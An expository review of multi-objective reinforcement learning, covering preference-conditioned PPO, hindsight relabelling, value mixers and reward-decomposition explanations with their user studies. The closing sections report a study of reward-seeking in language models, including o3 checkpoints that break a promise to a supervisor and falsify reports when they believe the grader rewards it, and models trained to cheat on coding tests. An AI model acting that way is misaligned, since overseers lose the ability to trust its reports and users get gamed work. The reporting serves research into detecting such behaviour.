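A preference-conditioned policy can ignore the user's preference weights and behave almost the same way for every user. Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, designed a version of PPO called D3PO to prevent this. D3PO has a critic with one head per objective. It calculates PPO's clipped loss separately for each objective and applies the weights afterwards. A further term encourages the policy to act more differently for users whose weights are further apart.

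D3PO had the highest hypervolume on all six continuous-control tasks in the main comparison, including one with nine objectives. On a two-objective version of Ant, it scored 2.88, compared with 1.17 for the next best method. Without either the late weighting or the term for different behaviour, the policy for a simulated humanoid collapsed to a single trade-off.

Ambadkar and colleagues argue that summing the advantages early loses information, because opposing advantages cancel and the total magnitude falls by up to 65%. But cancellation isn't a loss in itself. If an action gains 3 weighted points for speed and loses 2.9 for energy, its overall benefit is 0.1. PPO's gradients are also additive, so early and late weighting give the same update unless clipping or normalisation changes it.

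Clipping makes a difference once the action's probability has risen to PPO's limit. The combined loss then has no gradient for this action, but the separate energy loss still pushes its probability back down. The benefit of late weighting must therefore come from how it interacts with clipping and normalisation. Normalising each objective's advantages also changes their relative weights, as in the multi-critic robot methods.

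Several rival methods received a sparsity score of 0.00 on the humanoid, which the paper also treats as a sign of total collapse. But sparsity measures how far apart the trade-offs are, and D3PO's own score of 0.003 would also round to 0.00. The plots are better evidence of collapse, because they show that some rivals found only one or two distinct trade-offs.

Coverage can also collapse because of how an agent reuses experience. Hindsight preference replay takes experience collected under one set of weights and stores it again with different ones. In *Hindsight Preference Replay Improves Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Shianifar, Schukat and Mason (2026) use both weights close to the original ones and weights that match the returns the agent achieved. Over five seeds, this increased hypervolume on five of six robot tasks, with clear statistical support on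 three. On the humanoid, average utility rose from 323 to 1,613.

A larger study reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Bonin, Strickland and Durand tested four algorithms on nine tasks, usually with 16 seeds, in *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (September 2026). Replacing the requested weights with the achieved ones harmed performance in 19 of the 36 algorithm-task combinations, by up to four standard deviations, and helped in only one.

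A hopping robot that falls over after a few dozen steps illustrates the problem. Its brief movement forward barely reflects the balance between speed and energy use that the user requested. The algorithm still treats the result as the trade-off the user wanted, and after many such episodes the critic has trained on only a narrow range of weights. In the cases where performance suffered, the agent achieved less than 90% of its normal utility for an average of 69% of possible preferences.

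The two studies may disagree because they replaced different amounts of data. In one of the harmed cases, Bonin and colleagues found that performance didn't fall when they changed the weights of half the experiences, fell slightly at three quarters, and collapsed when they changed all of them. Shianifar and colleagues kept the original experiences and tried training batches in which 30% to 70% of the data had new weights.

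Bonin and colleagues' remedy is to mix 75% requested weights with 25% achieved ones. This restored normal performance in 16 of the 19 harmed cases and cut the share of neglected preferences from 69% to 6%. Filtering out the experiences with the largest prediction errors worked less well. The critic usually had smaller errors on the relabelled data than on the original data, so it was learning accurately about too few trade-offs.

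They also found a simpler fault in the usual formula. It sets negative returns to zero before converting them into weights, so a pure penalty, such as one for energy use, can never receive any weight. Correcting this removed the apparent harm on a two-objective ant task. The 19 harmed cases are those that remained after the correction.

An agent trained on varied data may serve a user with fixed preferences less well. When Nauman and colleagues had their agent explore under several rewards instead of one, it became easier to steer towards other goals but did worse on its normal task. Training on varied rewards helped only when they told the network which reward applied.

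An agent may face new objectives as well as new weights. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) describes CORe3, a method that adds a head for each new objective and learns to predict the rewards for all the objectives so far. CORe3 uses weighted sums that the user supplies, and nobody has yet tested it with nonlinear trade-offs or with preferences that it must infer from experience. Teoh, Varakantham and Vamplew (2025) point out in *On Generalization Across Environments In Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that new environments add a further difficulty, because the agent must transfer a whole set of trade-offs instead of one policy.

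### Learning how to combine the values

The utility functions in these examples are fixed formulas, but in some research on teams of agents, a network learns the combining function instead. *A Recipe for Stable Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Lee and Zhang, 2026) studies teams in which each agent has its own value prediction and the algorithm learns from recorded data without further practice. The paper compares fully separate critics, a plain sum of the agents' values, and a mixer, a small network that combines the values nonlinearly. The mixer's output can never fall when one agent's value rises, so each agent can still choose its own best action.

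On recordings of expert behaviour in a two-agent version of Ant, the separate and summed critics stayed stable, but in every seed the mixer's values grew exponentially and its loss rose by several orders of magnitude. The large values produced large policy updates, which made the critic's targets worse.

Lee and colleagues explain the growth with a linear approximation, in which errors grow if the discount factor times the size of the mixer's slope is greater than 1. But a plain sum of two values was stable, even though its slope of (1, 1) has length √2, which makes the product greater than 1 at a discount factor of 0.99. The criterion therefore can't be the whole explanation. The mixer may have diverged because it also learns its slopes, so it can raise its output by increasing both the agents' values and the slopes that multiply them.

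Their remedy divides the critic's errors by the spread of the values in each training batch, so the updates no longer grow with the values. The division doesn't change which predictions are correct. It stopped the divergence, and the mixer then came first or second in 17 of 24 comparisons across different training methods.

The mixer can also represent teamwork that a sum can't. In a small test game, two agents choose between a safe option worth 7 and a risky one worth up to 8. With the summed critic, they wrongly chose the safe one. For example, suppose the risky option gives a reward of 8 if both agents press a button and nothing otherwise. If all four combinations are equally common in the data, the closest-fitting sum predicts only 6 when both press, so the safe option looks better.

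The comparison between agents and objectives is limited because they differ in several ways. If a reward is a weighted sum, the values of its weighted parts add up exactly to the total value under a shared policy, but a team's value generally isn't a sum of functions that each depend on one agent's own observations and action. Each agent also picks its own action, whereas all the objectives of a single agent share one. The mixer's training signal comes from the combined value, while an ordinary multi-objective agent trains each head on its own reward. If such an agent chooses actions by applying min(x, y) to its heads, interference can occur, but the mixer's feedback loop does not, because the heads don't learn through the utility function. The loop could occur if a network learned the utility function and the heads trained on its output.

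## Whether decomposed values reveal what an agent is after

Unlike a single critic, separate value heads show a designer the individual gains and losses an agent expects from each action. These predictions aren't necessarily the agent's reasons, because an agent can expect a reward without acting for the sake of it. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats them as reasons when it says that, to understand a choice, "it is sufficient to look at" the type of reward the agent seeks to maximise. The heads have still helped engineers find faults, and charts of their values have helped people in experiments describe what agents prioritise.

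### Comparing two actions

Suppose the lander is coming down a little too fast, and six heads predict these weighted values for firing the main engine and for doing nothing:

| Component | Main engine | Nothing | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Landing | 60 | 55 | +5 |
| Crash | −6 | −8 | +2 |
| Speed (shaping) | −3 | −12 | +9 |
| Angle (shaping) | −4 | −3 | −1 |
| Distance to pad (shaping) | 80 | 80 | 0 |
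| Fuel | −13 | −2 | −11 |
| Composite value | 114 | 110 | +4 |

Juozapaitis and colleagues call the last column a reward difference explanation. For actions $a_1$ and $a_2$, with the weights already included in the values, its entries are

$$\Delta_i = Q_i(s,a_1) - Q_i(s,a_2).$$

The distance head has the largest value by far, but it doesn't affect this choice because its value is 80 points for either action. Without that head, the composite values would be 34 and 30, and the agent would still fire the engine. The 80 points may be why the lander flew towards the pad at all, but a reward difference can't show this because it only explains one choice in one state.

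Six differences are easy to take in, but some rewards have many more parts. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore shorten the list to a minimal sufficient explanation, which consists of two sets:

1. Add up the disadvantages of the chosen action. Here they are 11 for fuel and 1 for angle, so d = 12.
2. Collect advantages, largest first, until they outweigh d. Speed gives only 9, but speed and landing give 14. These two form the first set, MSX⁺.
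3. Leave out the smallest member of that set and add up the rest, which gives v = 9.
4. Collect disadvantages, largest first, until they outweigh v. Fuel is enough by itself, so it is the only member of the second set, MSX⁻.

In symbols, each set is the smallest one that satisfies

$$\sum_{i \in \text{MSX}^+} \Delta_i > d, \qquad \sum_{i \in \text{MSX}^-} |\Delta_i| > v.$$

The first set contains speed and landing, the agent's reasons for firing the engine, and the second contains fuel, the reason against it. The first set needs both reasons because speed's 9 points alone would not outweigh fuel's 11. The explanation leaves out the crash, angle and distance heads.

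### Measuring influence on a continuous action

Comparing actions in pairs works when there are four of them, but a throttle has infinitely many settings. MacGlashan and colleagues devised a measure of influence for SAC-D that handles this case. Ideally, they would train a second agent without component i and measure how far its actions differ from the first agent's. That would take an extra training run for every component, so they simplify twice. They keep the current agent's heads and ask how its best action would change without component i. Then, instead of searching for the best action, they compare single uphill steps from the current action a:

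$$I_i = \lambda\,\big\|\nabla_a Q(s,a) - \nabla_a Q_{\neg i}(s,a)\big\|.$$

Here $Q_{\neg i}$ is the composite value without component i, and λ is the step size. Since the composite value is a weighted sum, everything except component i cancels, and the measure reduces to

$$I_i = \lambda\,|w_i|\,\big\|\nabla_a Q_i(s,a)\big\|.$$

A component's influence is therefore how steeply its weighted value changes with the action. Dividing this by the sum of all components' influences gives the component's share.

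Suppose the throttle a runs from 0 to 1. The landing head predicts $60 - 50(a-0.6)^2$, the fuel head predicts $-10a$ and the distance head predicts 80 whatever the throttle. The composite value is highest at a = 0.5, where the heads look like this:

| Component | Value | Slope | Share of influence | Best throttle without it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Landing | 59.5 | 10 | 50% | 0 |
| Fuel | −5 | −10 | 50% | 0.6 |
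| Distance | 80 | 0 | 0% | 0.5 |

In an example from MacGlashan and colleagues, the component with the largest value also has no influence on the agent's choice, because that value is almost the same for every possible action.

In the table, removing the landing head would move the throttle five times as far as removing the fuel head, but the second simplification gives both a share of 50%. The components' slopes cancel at a peak of the composite value, so when there is one control and only two components have a slope, each always gets half. The shares can differ when there are more components or controls, but they still measure slopes, not how much the agent's action would change if a component were removed.

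### What engineers found with these tools

In Lunar Lander, Juozapaitis and colleagues examined two agents that landed reliably and were surprised to find that shaping rewards governed almost all of the agents' decisions. In one state near the pad, they expected avoiding a crash to matter most, but the shaping rewards for speed and distance dominated the minimal sufficient explanation. They describe this as typical of the other decisions they examined but don't give a count.

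The influence measure gave similar results for SAC-D. Over ten training runs on a lander with continuous controls, MacGlashan and colleagues found that the shaping rewards for position, angle and speed kept a large share of the influence. The landing reward had almost none at the start of training. The crash penalty's share started high and then shrank, which suggests that the agent first learned not to crash. Several components never had much influence, so a designer might drop them or investigate why.

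A designer should know if an agent relies on shaping, because a small mistake in the shaping could then do a lot of damage. It is harder to conclude that these agents were after a low speed instead of a landing, because a slow approach earns shaping points and also leads to a landing. The landing head may also show little difference between actions even if the agent prioritizes landing, because a competent policy can correct one bad engine burst on the next step. The chance of landing is then nearly the same whichever action comes first, while the speed reward changes at once.

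Comparing a head's predictions with the agent's actual returns is more conclusive, since the returns give a correct answer to check against. MacGlashan and colleagues noticed that all of SAC-D's predictions went flat near the end of each lander episode. That was roughly correct for most components, but not for landing. The simulator gives the landing reward many steps after touchdown, and the state doesn't change in between. With a discount factor of 0.99, the correct prediction for a 100-point reward rises from about 61 when it is 50 steps away to 100 when it arrives, but a network that receives the same input at every step can only give one prediction.

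MacGlashan and colleagues added an input for how long the craft has been still, and the landing predictions after touchdown became much more accurate. A single critic would have made the same mistake, but the separate heads showed which reward was responsible. The agent could already land before the change, so the new input corrected a prediction rather than a failing policy.

The crash head had a different fault. Once the agent had learned to land, the head's predictions fluctuated around zero, although a penalty can't have a positive value. Limiting its predictions and targets to zero or below fixed the sign but didn't change how well the agent learned, so a head can be visibly wrong without affecting what the agent does. Juozapaitis and colleagues found a more serious version of this fault under local-greedy bootstrapping, where the positive values were much larger.

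On the harder two-legged walker, MacGlashan and colleagues plotted each component's share of influence during a single attempt. The forward reward outweighed the penalty for falling until the robot was about to drop into a pit. The penalty then outweighed the forward reward until the robot had steadied itself, and did so again when the robot could no longer move forward. They conclude that this agent prefers standing to falling when it is stuck, and suggest that more exploration might get it past the obstacle.

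These are good examples of debugging, and diagnosing the missing input led to a fix that worked. But the people who built the tools chose the examples, and neither team compared engineers who had component values with engineers who didn't.

### What people learn from reward bars

Juozapaitis and colleagues designed their charts for experts. Several of the same researchers then tested reward bars, which show each component's value for each action, on people with no background in AI. In Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, 124 participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game. At each of 14 decisions, the agent had to attack something in one of four parts of a map. It had a separate network for each of its six rewards, which were for damaging or destroying enemy forts, friendly forts and towns.

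Participants guessed the agent's move and then saw what it did. One group got no explanation, one saw reward bars, one saw saliency maps and one saw both. A saliency map highlights the parts of the input that a prediction is most sensitive to. At the end, everyone described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

Only the group that saw both explanations scored significantly higher than the group that saw neither (p = 0.005). When Anderson and colleagues pooled the two groups that saw bars and compared them with the two that didn't, the bars had a significant effect (p = 0.012). The same comparison for saliency maps was not significant (p = 0.086).

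The scoring may have favoured people who saw the bars. One of the four basic ideas, worth a quarter of the marks, was that the agent tries to maximise its score, and the tutorial introduced the bars as "the AI's prediction for the score it will receive in the future". Of the 46 people who mentioned this idea, 36 had seen the bars, and some of those 36 may have been repeating the tutorial.

Better descriptions didn't lead to better predictions. No group became more accurate at guessing the agent's moves over the 14 decisions, and results varied widely between decisions. At one, everyone who had only the reward bars guessed wrong, apparently because the bars don't show how much the agent's choice depended on its own health. At three others, people with both explanations did worst and people with neither did best. The group with both also ran out of time on 17 occasions, compared with 10 for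 the other three groups combined.

The bars did reveal that the agent expected penalties for harming its own side even when it attacked enemies. Eight participants noticed this, and all eight had seen the bars. The agent had learned with Sarsa, so its values reflected the random moves it made while exploring, as in the earlier cliff example. Anyone who took the bars as a description of the finished agent would have overestimated how likely it was to hit its own side.

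*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) reports two later studies on a narrower question, whether people could tell which rewards an agent prioritised. In one, 127 people judged four agents that drove a car on a motorway, and in the other, 159 judged three that played Ms. Pac-Man. For each pair of rewards, such as those for speeding up and keeping to the right-hand lane, participants decided which the agent prioritised or whether it was indifferent. Only some participants saw reward bars. The examples were chosen either at random or by HIGHLIGHTS, a method that picks moments when the choice of action makes a large difference.

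The bars raised the share of correct answers in both games. All comparisons with the groups without bars were significant (p < 0.02 for driving and p < 0.001 for Ms. Pac-Man). HIGHLIGHTS helped only in Ms. Pac-Man, and adding it to the bars did not significantly improve overall results in either game. It may have helped in close cases. For the fastest driver, which earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, 55% of answers were correct with bars and HIGHLIGHTS, compared with 44% with bars and random moments, but the uncertainty ranges overlap. Participants' confidence and satisfaction hardly depended on whether they saw the bars.

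This is the best evidence that reward bars work by themselves, but it has three weaknesses. The groups with bars saw still images while the groups without them watched videos, so the bars were not the only difference between the groups. The agents learned with local-greedy bootstrapping, which can make heads misleading. The published check compared the agents' total rewards with an ordinary agent's, but did not compare the heads with the returns they should predict.

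The third concerns what counted as a correct answer. In the driving task, the answers followed from the rewards the designers had set. In Ms. Pac-Man, the size of a reward doesn't determine what an agent prefers, because a level has far more ordinary pellets than anything else. Septon and colleagues therefore judged the agents' preferences from their actions and Q-values over several games. People with reward bars saw the same kind of numbers that had helped set the correct answers. Septon and colleagues suggest that the bars may have been too well suited to the task.

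Reward bars don't show what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. *Explaining Agent Preferences & Behavior* (Septon, Amitai and Amir, 2023) addressed this with contrastive highlights, short videos that show the agent's chosen action next to its second choice, after which the simulated agent returns to its usual policy. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) describes the method, now called COViz, more fully and reports two studies with driving agents. In the first, each of 115 people saw one kind of explanation. In the second, 49 people saw bars, videos and the combination, with a different agent for each.

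| Explanation | Correct, first study | Correct, second study |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Summary of the agent's behaviour | 31% | not tested |
| Contrastive videos | 42% | 40% |
| Reward bars | 45% | 48% |
| Bars and videos | 64% | 63% |

In both studies, reward bars and videos together were significantly better than either alone, and the difference between bars and videos was not significant. The second study always showed the combination last, after participants had had some practice, but the first study doesn't have this problem and gave almost the same result. If people could again answer that the agent was indifferent, as the shorter paper describes, guessing would be right about a third of the time, so people who saw only reward bars would have scored not far above chance.

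The combination of bars and videos helped people most, but they didn't enjoy it. In the second study, 53% ranked it last and 57% ranked the videos first. Confidence and satisfaction didn't differ significantly between the explanations. Amitai and colleagues repeated the test with moments chosen at random. When those moments weren't informative, people who saw only bars or only videos did worse than a coin toss.

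It is also unclear whether people can use what they learn. *GANterfactual-RL* (2023) explained agents with altered images of the game instead of reward bars. Its participants understood the agents' strategies better but were no better at choosing the right agent for a task.

No user studies of reward bars appear to have been published in 2025 or 2026. Newer work has mostly extended the tools. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025), for example, predicts how much of each component the agent will collect at each future step. This distinguishes a near-certain landing about 50 steps away from a 60% chance of landing on the next step, both of which could produce a landing value of 60.

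### Why a predicted reward is not a motive

Even an accurate head can have a misleading name, because the name describes the reward the head learned to predict and not the features it uses to predict it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, describe a well-known agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training, and the agent learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. If that agent had had a coin head, the head would have predicted the coin reward correctly and given the highest value to running right. An observer would have concluded that the agent was after the coin, but the head could have made all its predictions from the agent's position.

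The heads also include rewards that make no difference to the choice. In the lander example, the crash head's value is 2 points higher for firing the engine, so it appears among the advantages of firing, although the agent would fire the engine without those 2 points.

The reasons also depend on how the designer divides the reward. Suppose the lander had one head for the outcome, covering both landing and crashing, and two for speed, with 6 of the 9 points going to vertical speed and 3 to sideways speed. The largest advantage of firing the engine would then be the outcome, at 7 points, rather than speed, as it was with the original heads. The agent's composite values and its choice would stay the same. In *TalkToAgent* (2025), a language model makes the division when prompted to rewrite the reward function's code with separate, named components. If a network instead learns the components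 from the total reward, even their values aren't unique.

The predictions can also be wrong. MacGlashan and colleagues warn that component values are the agent's beliefs and not the truth, and that people who rely on them for real decisions could reach wrong conclusions.

How directly the heads affect behaviour depends on the algorithm. A Q-learning agent takes the action with the highest composite value, so a change in one head can change the action immediately. In SAC-D, the heads are used to train the actor, but the trained actor chooses actions without them, so deleting the critic after training would not change the agent's behaviour.

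The link between predicted values and behavior is weaker still when the policy learns from observed returns, as it largely does in PPO. Suppose that in some state the lander's return averages 80 when it fires the engine and 70 when it doesn't. If the critic predicts 75, the advantages are 5 and −5. If it wrongly predicts 50, they are 30 and 20. The advantage of firing is 10 higher in both cases, so on average the policy still learns to prefer it, although an inaccurate critic makes learning noisier. PPO usually includes some bootstrapping too, so part of the critic's error still affects what the policy learns. MacGlashan and colleagues list this weaker link as a limit of their approach. Many of these critics also predict only the value of a state, so they can't provide a bar for each action.

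### What a causal test requires

Moving the coin to the left is a causal test of what the agent is after. An agent that is after the coin will turn left, and one that has learned to run right will miss it. The test works because the two motives lead to different actions and the agent can see the change. Changing the reward formula after training wouldn't affect the agent's behavior, since a trained policy normally doesn't observe its rewards. Retraining without one reward component shows what that component contributes to learning, but it produces a different agent.

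Researchers can also intervene on a head. *Strategy Masking* (Keane, Keyser and Kedziora, 2025) trained agents to play Coup, a card game in which players can gain by claiming cards they don't hold. The agents earned 10 points for winning and 1 point each for a successful lie, for catching an opponent's lie and for provoking a mistaken challenge. Each reward had its own dimension in the Q-values. When the researchers set the weight on the lying values to zero or below after training, the agents lied less and could still win games.

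This shows that the lying values affected the agents' choices, which the design nearly guarantees because the agents act on the weighted sum. It doesn't show why an agent lies. Suppose a bluff has a lying value of 0.8 and a winning value of 6, while the best honest move has values of 0 and 5.5. With the lying head switched off, the bluff still leads by 6 to 5.5, because lying also helps the agent win, and the winning value includes that benefit without separating it out. With a weight of −1 on lying, the bluff drops to 5.2 and the agent plays honestly. If an agent stops lying only at the negative weight, it was lying at least partly to win.

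### A motive that no component names

Højmark and colleagues ran a causal test of whether language models do what their users and developers want or what they believe will be rewarded by the grader, the automated process that scores their outputs. They call the second tendency reward-seeking and measure it by how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about the grader. Both kinds of model behave the same way as long as the grader rewards what the developers intended.

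In the full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), the researchers changed those beliefs by training the model further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, that describe what different parties prefer. For example, in one set of documents the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. They trained a second copy of the model on documents with the preferences swapped. The documents never describe how an AI model behaves, so the model can't simply imitate one. Stating the preferences in the prompt would be less reliable, because a model might disbelieve them or realise it was being tested.

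The conflict between the two parties is essential. In early trials with one party at a time, models assumed that others shared its preference. One model, which the researchers had trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that European law favoured comprehensions and decided that the leadership must want them too. With opposed preferences, the model has to take a side. If G is the grader, D the other party and f a feature such as using comprehensions, the measure is

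$$\text{gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f).$$

The first term is how often the model uses the feature when only the grader wants it, and the second is how often it does so when only the other party wants it. A positive gap means the model follows the grader's preference more than the other party's.

To check the measure, Højmark and colleagues trained three models to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the measure identified the right party for each model. On three other sets of tasks, it was right for two of the models, but the one trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. They also tested the measure on two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained until they cheated on coding tests. The average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 percentage points before that training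 to 86 after it for one model, and from 2 to 15 for the other.

The main experiment used four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. On average over 14 sets of coding tasks, the later versions sided more with the grader, while conflicts between the other parties changed the models' behaviour comparatively little.

One test involved honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and then needed that tool to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

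| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

In each case, the documents attributed the opposite preference to OpenAI's leadership. The late version's honesty therefore depended mostly on what it thought the grader wanted. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, gave a similar result.

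This is strong evidence about these versions of o3, because the early and late ones trained on the same documents but only the late ones responded so strongly. Højmark and colleagues looked for other explanations, such as later versions absorbing the documents better, and found none that explained the change. But the versions come from a single training run, most of the tasks were short, and the extra training could have altered the models in ways the researchers didn't measure.

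Højmark and colleagues don't discuss value heads, so applying their result to value heads is an inference. Suppose two coding models each have one head for passing tests, one for correct format and one for short answers. One model tries to write what its users want, and the other tries to please the grader. While the grader rewards what users want, the two could write the same programs and earn the same component rewards, so accurate heads would predict the same values for both. The models would behave differently only once they believed that the grader and the users disagreed, and the values from training don't cover that case.

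A model that seeks the grader's approval pursues whatever the total reward contains, so its motive doesn't correspond to any one component. Adding a fourth head for approval wouldn't reveal that motive either, because the head would be trained to predict the total reward, which the composite value already predicts.
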